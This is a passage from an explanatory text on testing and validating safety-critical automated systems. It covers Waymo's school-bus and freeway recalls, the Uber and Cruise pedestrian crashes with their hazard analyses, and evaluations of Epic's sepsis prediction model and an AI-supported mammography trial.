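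A more basic criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. Waymo also lacks the mileage data to adjust for the time of day.

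None of these criticisms comes close to accounting for an 82% reduction. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where Waymo operates.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), concludes that similar incidents had probably happened before, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

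The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. A software release dated 20 August changed how the car predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and the car moved off. Tests of the new prediction method on its own might well have shown an improvement, because the fault lay in how another part of the system used the predictions.

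Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed a recall in December. Neither the update nor a test on a closed course ended the violations. An Austin school official said that the district had provided seven buses for the four-hour test, and that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

The next failure was partly due to a remote assistant's error. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator NTSB, states that the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers also make this error, and five passed the same bus. The system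 includes the remote assistant, so evidence about the driving software alone could not cover this failure.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

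### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Failures in freeway construction zones also recurred after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced new measures and lifted the restriction. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some cases the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both. Waymo stopped freeway trips again, updated the software and resumed on 25 June.

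*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off by cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide.

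| Problem | Cars recalled | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | NHTSA is reviewing the remedy |
| Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Waymo limited access to some faster roads while it worked on further safeguards |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Waymo updated the cars in June, but similar incidents followed |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway trips suspended, with no software remedy yet |
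| Failing to stay stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Waymo completed an update on 6 November |

Transport Topics reports that the flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio in April, when an empty car slowed down but still entered water it could not cross. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces the police recall to a collision in which something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer whose directions it was following. Federal investigations remain open into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries.

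### How a good average can hide a bad situation

Suppose a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly drives past 1% of the time. That is two illegal passes per million miles. If one pass in a thousand injures a child, the failure adds 0.002 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.670 to 0.672, a change far too small to detect. Over 271 million miles, the cars would pass about 540 buses illegally, and the most likely number of injuries would be zero.

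The freeway incidents were even less visible in the crash record. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall caused no collisions, so better injury-crash statistics would not have revealed them. Engineers had to examine each kind of situation separately and count violations as well as injuries.

Waymo's average safety record still matters. By Waymo's count, its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and a regulator that took them all off the road after each embarrassing video could cause more injuries than it prevented. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association made this argument when IIHS published its study. But a rare situation can be far more dangerous than the average, and its risk can fall on particular people, such as schoolchildren or road workers, who gain little from safer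 intersections. One severe crash can also end a programme, as happened to Uber and Cruise. Restricting the operational design domain, as California did for freeways, avoids the dangerous situation and keeps most of the benefit.

### What regulators require

US federal law does not require developers to get driving software approved before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards. NHTSA then relies on mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls, so it usually acts after something has gone wrong. States can add their own requirements, and California requires permits for driverless testing and operation. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's freeway restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

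The European Union requires approval in advance. If developers submit simulation results, its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems also requires them to show that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with those of physical tests. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

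The United Nations has drafted a similar regulation for worldwide use. It combines a safety case, an audit of the developer's safety management, track tests, tests in real traffic, and monitoring and reporting after release. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the full vehicle-regulation forum for adoption that June. A UN regulation binds only the countries that apply it. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but those countries would first have to write it into national law.

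Teoh and colleagues point out that American rules require operators to report their crashes but not their miles. The researchers could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

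## Two driverless-car crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Most of the failures behind Waymo's recalls hurt nobody, but two earlier crashes were far worse. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. In both cases the sensors had detected the pedestrian at least five seconds before impact, and investigators found no broken component.

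### Tempe: a pedestrian with no predicted path

On the night of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at 44 mph, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The following data come from the official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

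| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the next lane and stationary | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
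| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions. After each change, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object, and it could not calculate her speed from a single position.

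Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed speed, which required an unbroken series of detections that classified the person as a pedestrian.

### The second without braking

Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than 7 metres per second squared of braking, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car sounded no warning until the second had passed.

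After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound the alarm and slow gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop. The Volvo's brakes were capable of about 9 metres per second squared, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres if they had taken full effect instantly.

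Without the delay, the car would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, rather than 39, because its braking could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties of mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, a standard Volvo also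 avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

### The operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time to avoid the collision. It names her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

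Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the 2018 crash. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. People are poor at monitoring automation, and research cited by the NTSB shows that they get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Relying on an operator to intervene therefore became less safe as the software improved.

Several premises of the safety argument were false. The requirements did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The components did not work together as assumed, because the prediction software needed steady classifications that the perception software did not provide. The delay made sense only if the operator was watching the road.

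### San Francisco: two collisions and a pull-over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no operator in its car on the night of 2 October 2023. It commissioned two investigations of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of the technical one blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

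| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, with oncoming traffic in her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car starts to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
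| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

The software chose its response to a collision partly according to which side of the car had been hit. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before impact. But the pedestrian was on the ground, so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

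The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a place to stop. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

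Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, the ISO 21448 term for when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough.

### Could the car have avoided her?

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. The actual command came half a second later. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the latest time at which braking would have avoided contact.

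Their comparison with human drivers is more convincing. They estimate that a driver would have needed 3.1 to 4.2 seconds to react to the first collision and stop, but would have had only 2.9. However, they also state that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The car could also have been going more slowly. Koopman points out that it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but its planning accounted only for collisions with the Cruise car.

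The pull-over rule was therefore wrong for a car that could not reliably locate the person. The parts also worked badly together, because the collision detector depended on the tracker when tracking was hardest. The environment also differed from the one assumed, both in the Nissan driver's behaviour and in the lane edge on the map.

### What Cruise did afterwards

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise met regulators that day and showed, or tried to show, them a 45-second video that included it. In several meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted it too. Cruise kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

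Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof of intent to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, who remember the meetings differently. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed the pull-over.

This affected the risk to other people, although it did not cause the pedestrian's injuries. On 3 October Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, who called the crash an "edge case", and the chief operating officer decided against it. Cars with the same weakness stayed on the road for another three weeks, while regulators had to judge the risk from incomplete information.

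### Why component tests would have missed these failures

Uber could have tested its classifier by counting correct labels. Switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle" would have lowered the score, but the score would not have shown that each switch erased the object's history. A test of the prediction software would not have shown this either, because it would normally have supplied labels that stayed the same.

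In the same way, Cruise's collision detector could have passed tests that gave it accurate tracks, and the pull-over could have worked with nobody under the car. A test with a person lying against the bumper might have revealed that the laser sensors could not detect them properly, but it would not have shown that the car would then drive off.

Even driving the complete system may not reveal such a weakness. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. If an alert operator takes over each time, the software's failure goes unnoticed unless engineers work out what would have happened without the takeover, as Waymo did in its early tests.

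### Starting from parts that break

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Two long-established methods explain accidents mainly by the failure of parts.

A fault tree begins with an accident and works back to the failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR gates. Suppose the driving software, the factory braking and the operator each miss a pedestrian one time in 100. The car hits the pedestrian only if all three fail, which happens one time in a million if the failures are independent. Without the factory braking, the chance of a collision rises to one in 10,000. If the operator also looks away 34% of the time, it rises to about one in 300. The tree shows the effect of losing each safeguard, but its arithmetic is wrong if the operator pays less attention because the software seldom fails.

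In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work forwards to the consequences. For a laser sensor, they might write "no signal" and check that the car stops safely. This is a good way to find dangerous breakdowns, but Cruise's laser sensors had not broken down. An analyst could add "works, but cannot detect a person against the bumper", though listing breakdowns would not prompt them to do so.

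### Starting from unsafe actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, focuses instead on how a system is controlled. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they work out when it would be unsafe and then how the controller could come to give it, which can happen even when every part is working.

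STPA has four standard ways for a command to be unsafe. For Cruise's pull-over after a collision, they could give the following:

| Type | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The car stays in a fast lane and another vehicle hits it |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The car pulls over with a person underneath |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car moves before a remote assistant has seen the scene |
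| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car keeps going although something is resisting its wheels |

The second row leads to this line of analysis:

1. The loss to prevent is death or injury to a person outside the car.
2. The hazard is that the car moves while someone is underneath it.
3. The unsafe command is a pull-over, given after a collision while someone is underneath.
4. The software could give this command if its last tracked position for the person is wrong and no other feedback corrects it. A map error could add to the problem by making a safe stopping place seem unacceptable.
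5. The resulting requirement is that, after hitting anything that might be a person, the car must stay still until a source other than the tracker confirms that nobody is underneath.

Engineers can test this requirement by placing a dummy under a car, feeding the software a wrong position for the dummy, and checking that the car does not move.

The requirement also needs someone or something to give the confirmation. Koopman and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) both argue that the car should have waited for a remote assistant. Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. The first clip they received lasted three seconds and showed only the collision. Assistants can also make mistakes, as when Waymo's remote assistant misidentified a school bus. Analysts would therefore have to examine the assistant's permission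 to move as another command that could be unsafe.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of these cases is, and its results depend on who does the analysis. It can also produce more requirements than a company can easily test, so engineers still have to decide which matter most.

### The advantage of hindsight

The pull-over row is easy to write after reading the crash reports, but before the crash it would have been one of hundreds. According to Koopman, Cruise employees described the sequence of events as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Few people would have put a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another on a list of test scenarios, and a longer list would still have left out some other sequence.

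Staying still has risks too, and Cruise had received heavy criticism for stalled cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. Its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the formula for passed tests, that record supports only an upper limit of about one such injury per 1.7 million miles. It provides almost no evidence about what a car would do after injuring a pedestrian.

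This objection is stronger for the first collision than for the dragging, because designers can ask whether a car should move after hitting a person without having imagined the Nissan. Cruise's designers had already chosen an emergency stop for frontal impacts, but they had not allowed for the possibility that the software might get the location of the impact wrong. At Uber, the missing scenario was an ordinary one that the company already used in training.

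Since no list of scenarios is complete, a system also needs protection that does not depend on recognising the scenario. The Cruise car stopped because a check detected a mismatch in wheel speeds, although its software had not identified a person underneath. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. But the check took four seconds to trigger, and the car took another three to stop.

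### What changed, and how the programmes ended

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's past positions when the classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross at any point along the road. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the software brake hard to make an impact less severe. It also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away.

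When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the changes dealt with this crash, but weaker evidence that they would deal with others, because the developers already knew what the pedestrian would do.

Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

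Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so they would stay still after a similar collision. Its chief executive resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

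Cruise returned to public roads that year with human drivers on board, but never restarted its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. It moved the work to driver-assistance systems for its own cars.

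## A hospital sepsis alert: validation where the system is used

Uber's test car relied on an operator to step in when the software failed. A hospital alert reverses these roles, with software monitoring the patient's records and prompting a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do. The alert helps only if it comes before staff have noticed the problem and they then act on it.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model performed well in Epic's own evaluation but much worse in one by researchers at a hospital that used it.

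### A ward of 1,000 patients

An invented example shows what the figures in such evaluations mean. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward, 20 of them develop sepsis, and the model raises alerts as follows:

| | Developed sepsis | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity** is the share of sepsis patients who get an alert: 16/20, or 80%.
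- **Specificity** is the share of other patients who get none: 882/980, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct: 16/114, or 14%.

About six in seven alerts are false, even though the model is right about most patients with sepsis and most without it. This happens because only 2% of patients develop sepsis (the base rate). Among 1,000 patients, the model correctly flags 80% of the 20 who develop sepsis, which gives 16 true alerts, but it also flags 10% of the 980 who don't, which gives 98 false ones. If half the patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 400 true alerts and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 89%.

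The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On this ward there are 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs. If the model gives only two scores, "alert" and "no alert", the sepsis patient scores higher in 16 × 882 = 14,112 pairs and ties in 5,096, so

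*AUC = (14,112 + 5,096/2) / 19,600 = 0.85*

AUC does not depend on the base rate, so even a high value such as 0.85 does not show what share of alerts are false. AUC also rises when an evaluation includes more easy cases. Adding 1,000 healthy visitors who never trigger an alert would raise it to about 0.88 without changing any alerts on the ward.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Suppose the model gives the 114 patients with alerts a 40% risk of sepsis and the other 886 a 1% risk. The actual rates are 14% and 0.45%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

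*0.114 × |0.40 − 0.140| + 0.886 × |0.01 − 0.0045| ≈ 0.034*

The calibration error looks small because most patients are in the low-risk group, but a doctor who reads "40%" sees a figure nearly three times the true risk. Replacing 40% with 14% would correct this without changing the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 2% would have no calibration error, but it would be useless because it couldn't identify which patients were at higher risk.

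### The 2021 validation

External validation means testing a model on patients from outside the organisations that supplied its development data. Epic developed its model on 405,000 patient encounters at three organisations, which did not include the University of Michigan's hospital. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan examined the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

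The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12%, and the sensitivity was 33%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

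University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it set the onset of sepsis at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition. So the model may well have met its developer's requirement, to predict when staff would respond to sepsis, but a hospital needs a warning before they respond.

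### What the staff already knew

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at the same hospital and progressively removed the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
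| Also before staff ordered any test or treatment suggesting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis. A patient with an alert at that stage was therefore about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

The problem is called label leakage, meaning that the model's inputs contain traces of the answer. Staff order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, and the original model used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Removing later scores also leaves the model with fewer measurements, which may explain some of the fall in AUC. But a hospital has only those few measurements when an early warning would be most useful.

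### Epic's reply and the second version

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the 2021 results, objecting that the researchers chose a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds.

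Epic's better argument is that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The model flagged these patients, who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Those alerts could have been valuable, but there were 38 alerts for each such patient.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and can be trained on each hospital's own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had tuned it locally. To compare them, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases:

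| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before staff first acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site and kept most of its accuracy when researchers counted only scores from before staff acted. The AUC was lower at Oregon than at MetroHealth, but alerts at Oregon were more often correct because sepsis was over three times as common there.

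The last row weakens the result for Michigan. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour. If these patients, who made up 30% of cases, count as missed, the model caught 60% of the other 70%, or 42% of all cases. Staff may already have been treating many of the excluded patients, but the model did not help find them.

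The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing staff the results. This approach, called silent mode, lets a hospital validate a model before it can affect anyone's care. Under three standard definitions, the same 198,494 encounters contained between 2,366 and 5,832 cases of sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

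Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Including them raised the overall AUC, as including the healthy visitors did in the invented ward.

The AUC also fell to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before staff ordered a lactate test, a common early check for sepsis. The fall was much smaller at Wong and colleagues' four sites, so it remains unclear how much the new version depends on what staff have already noticed.

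The calibration error was 0.05 under the same definition. That would be small for a common condition, but only 2.9% of these encounters involved sepsis, so the average gap between predicted and observed risk was larger than the average risk. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures count each patient once, usually by the highest score. Staff, however, see a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the second version without local tuning:

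| | Per patient | Per prediction | Per prediction, with muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 | Not given |

Counting by patient overstates the model's performance in two ways. For patients with sepsis, this method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alerts are not counted. Most other patients go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alert.

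Measuring accuracy per prediction also has problems. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged them, weighting each by its number of predictions. This gives weight to later hours, even though 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Wong and colleagues pooled the hours, used locally tuned models, and found per-prediction AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. The true value for any hospital depends on how its staff use the alerts.

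The last column of the table concerns muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden on staff. But in Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour mute made the alerts almost worthless, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. A hospital therefore needs to validate its muting rule along with the model.

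### The clinician as part of the system

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones. On the invented ward, if a nurse acted on only a random half of the alerts, the system's sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40% with no change in the model. Hospitals without Epic's model often use simpler scoring rules that also raise false alarms. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director says the model alerted for 27% fewer patients than one widely used set of criteria.

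Clinicians can also trust software too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. With a sepsis model, staff might similarly be reassured by the absence of an alert, even though the original model missed two-thirds of cases.

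A weak model can still help if hospitals use it well. In a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received sepsis alerts. NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths among patients flagged by a digital alert in London. Deaths also fell in a study of a different Epic model, which automatically called the hospital's emergency team (Cheng, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*).

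The last two results are associations, so other improvements in care during the same period could explain part of them. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths or other patient outcomes.

### A randomised trial of AI and radiologists together

The strongest evidence of this kind comes from breast screening. In a retrospective study, researchers run an AI on old mammograms and compare its answers with known diagnoses. This measures the AI's accuracy but not how radiologists will react to it. A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of the AI and the radiologists' reactions, because researchers assign patients to the new system at random.

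The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them:

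| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not increase the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial met its aim. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 18%.

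Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would have been about 78%, so most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Finding out whether they are would require longer follow-up and eventually a comparison of deaths.

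Even so, the trial is good evidence that this combination of software and radiologists can reduce the reading workload without missing many more cancers. It does not show that another product, or radiologists with different habits, would do as well. England began its own trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

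### Why validation continues after release

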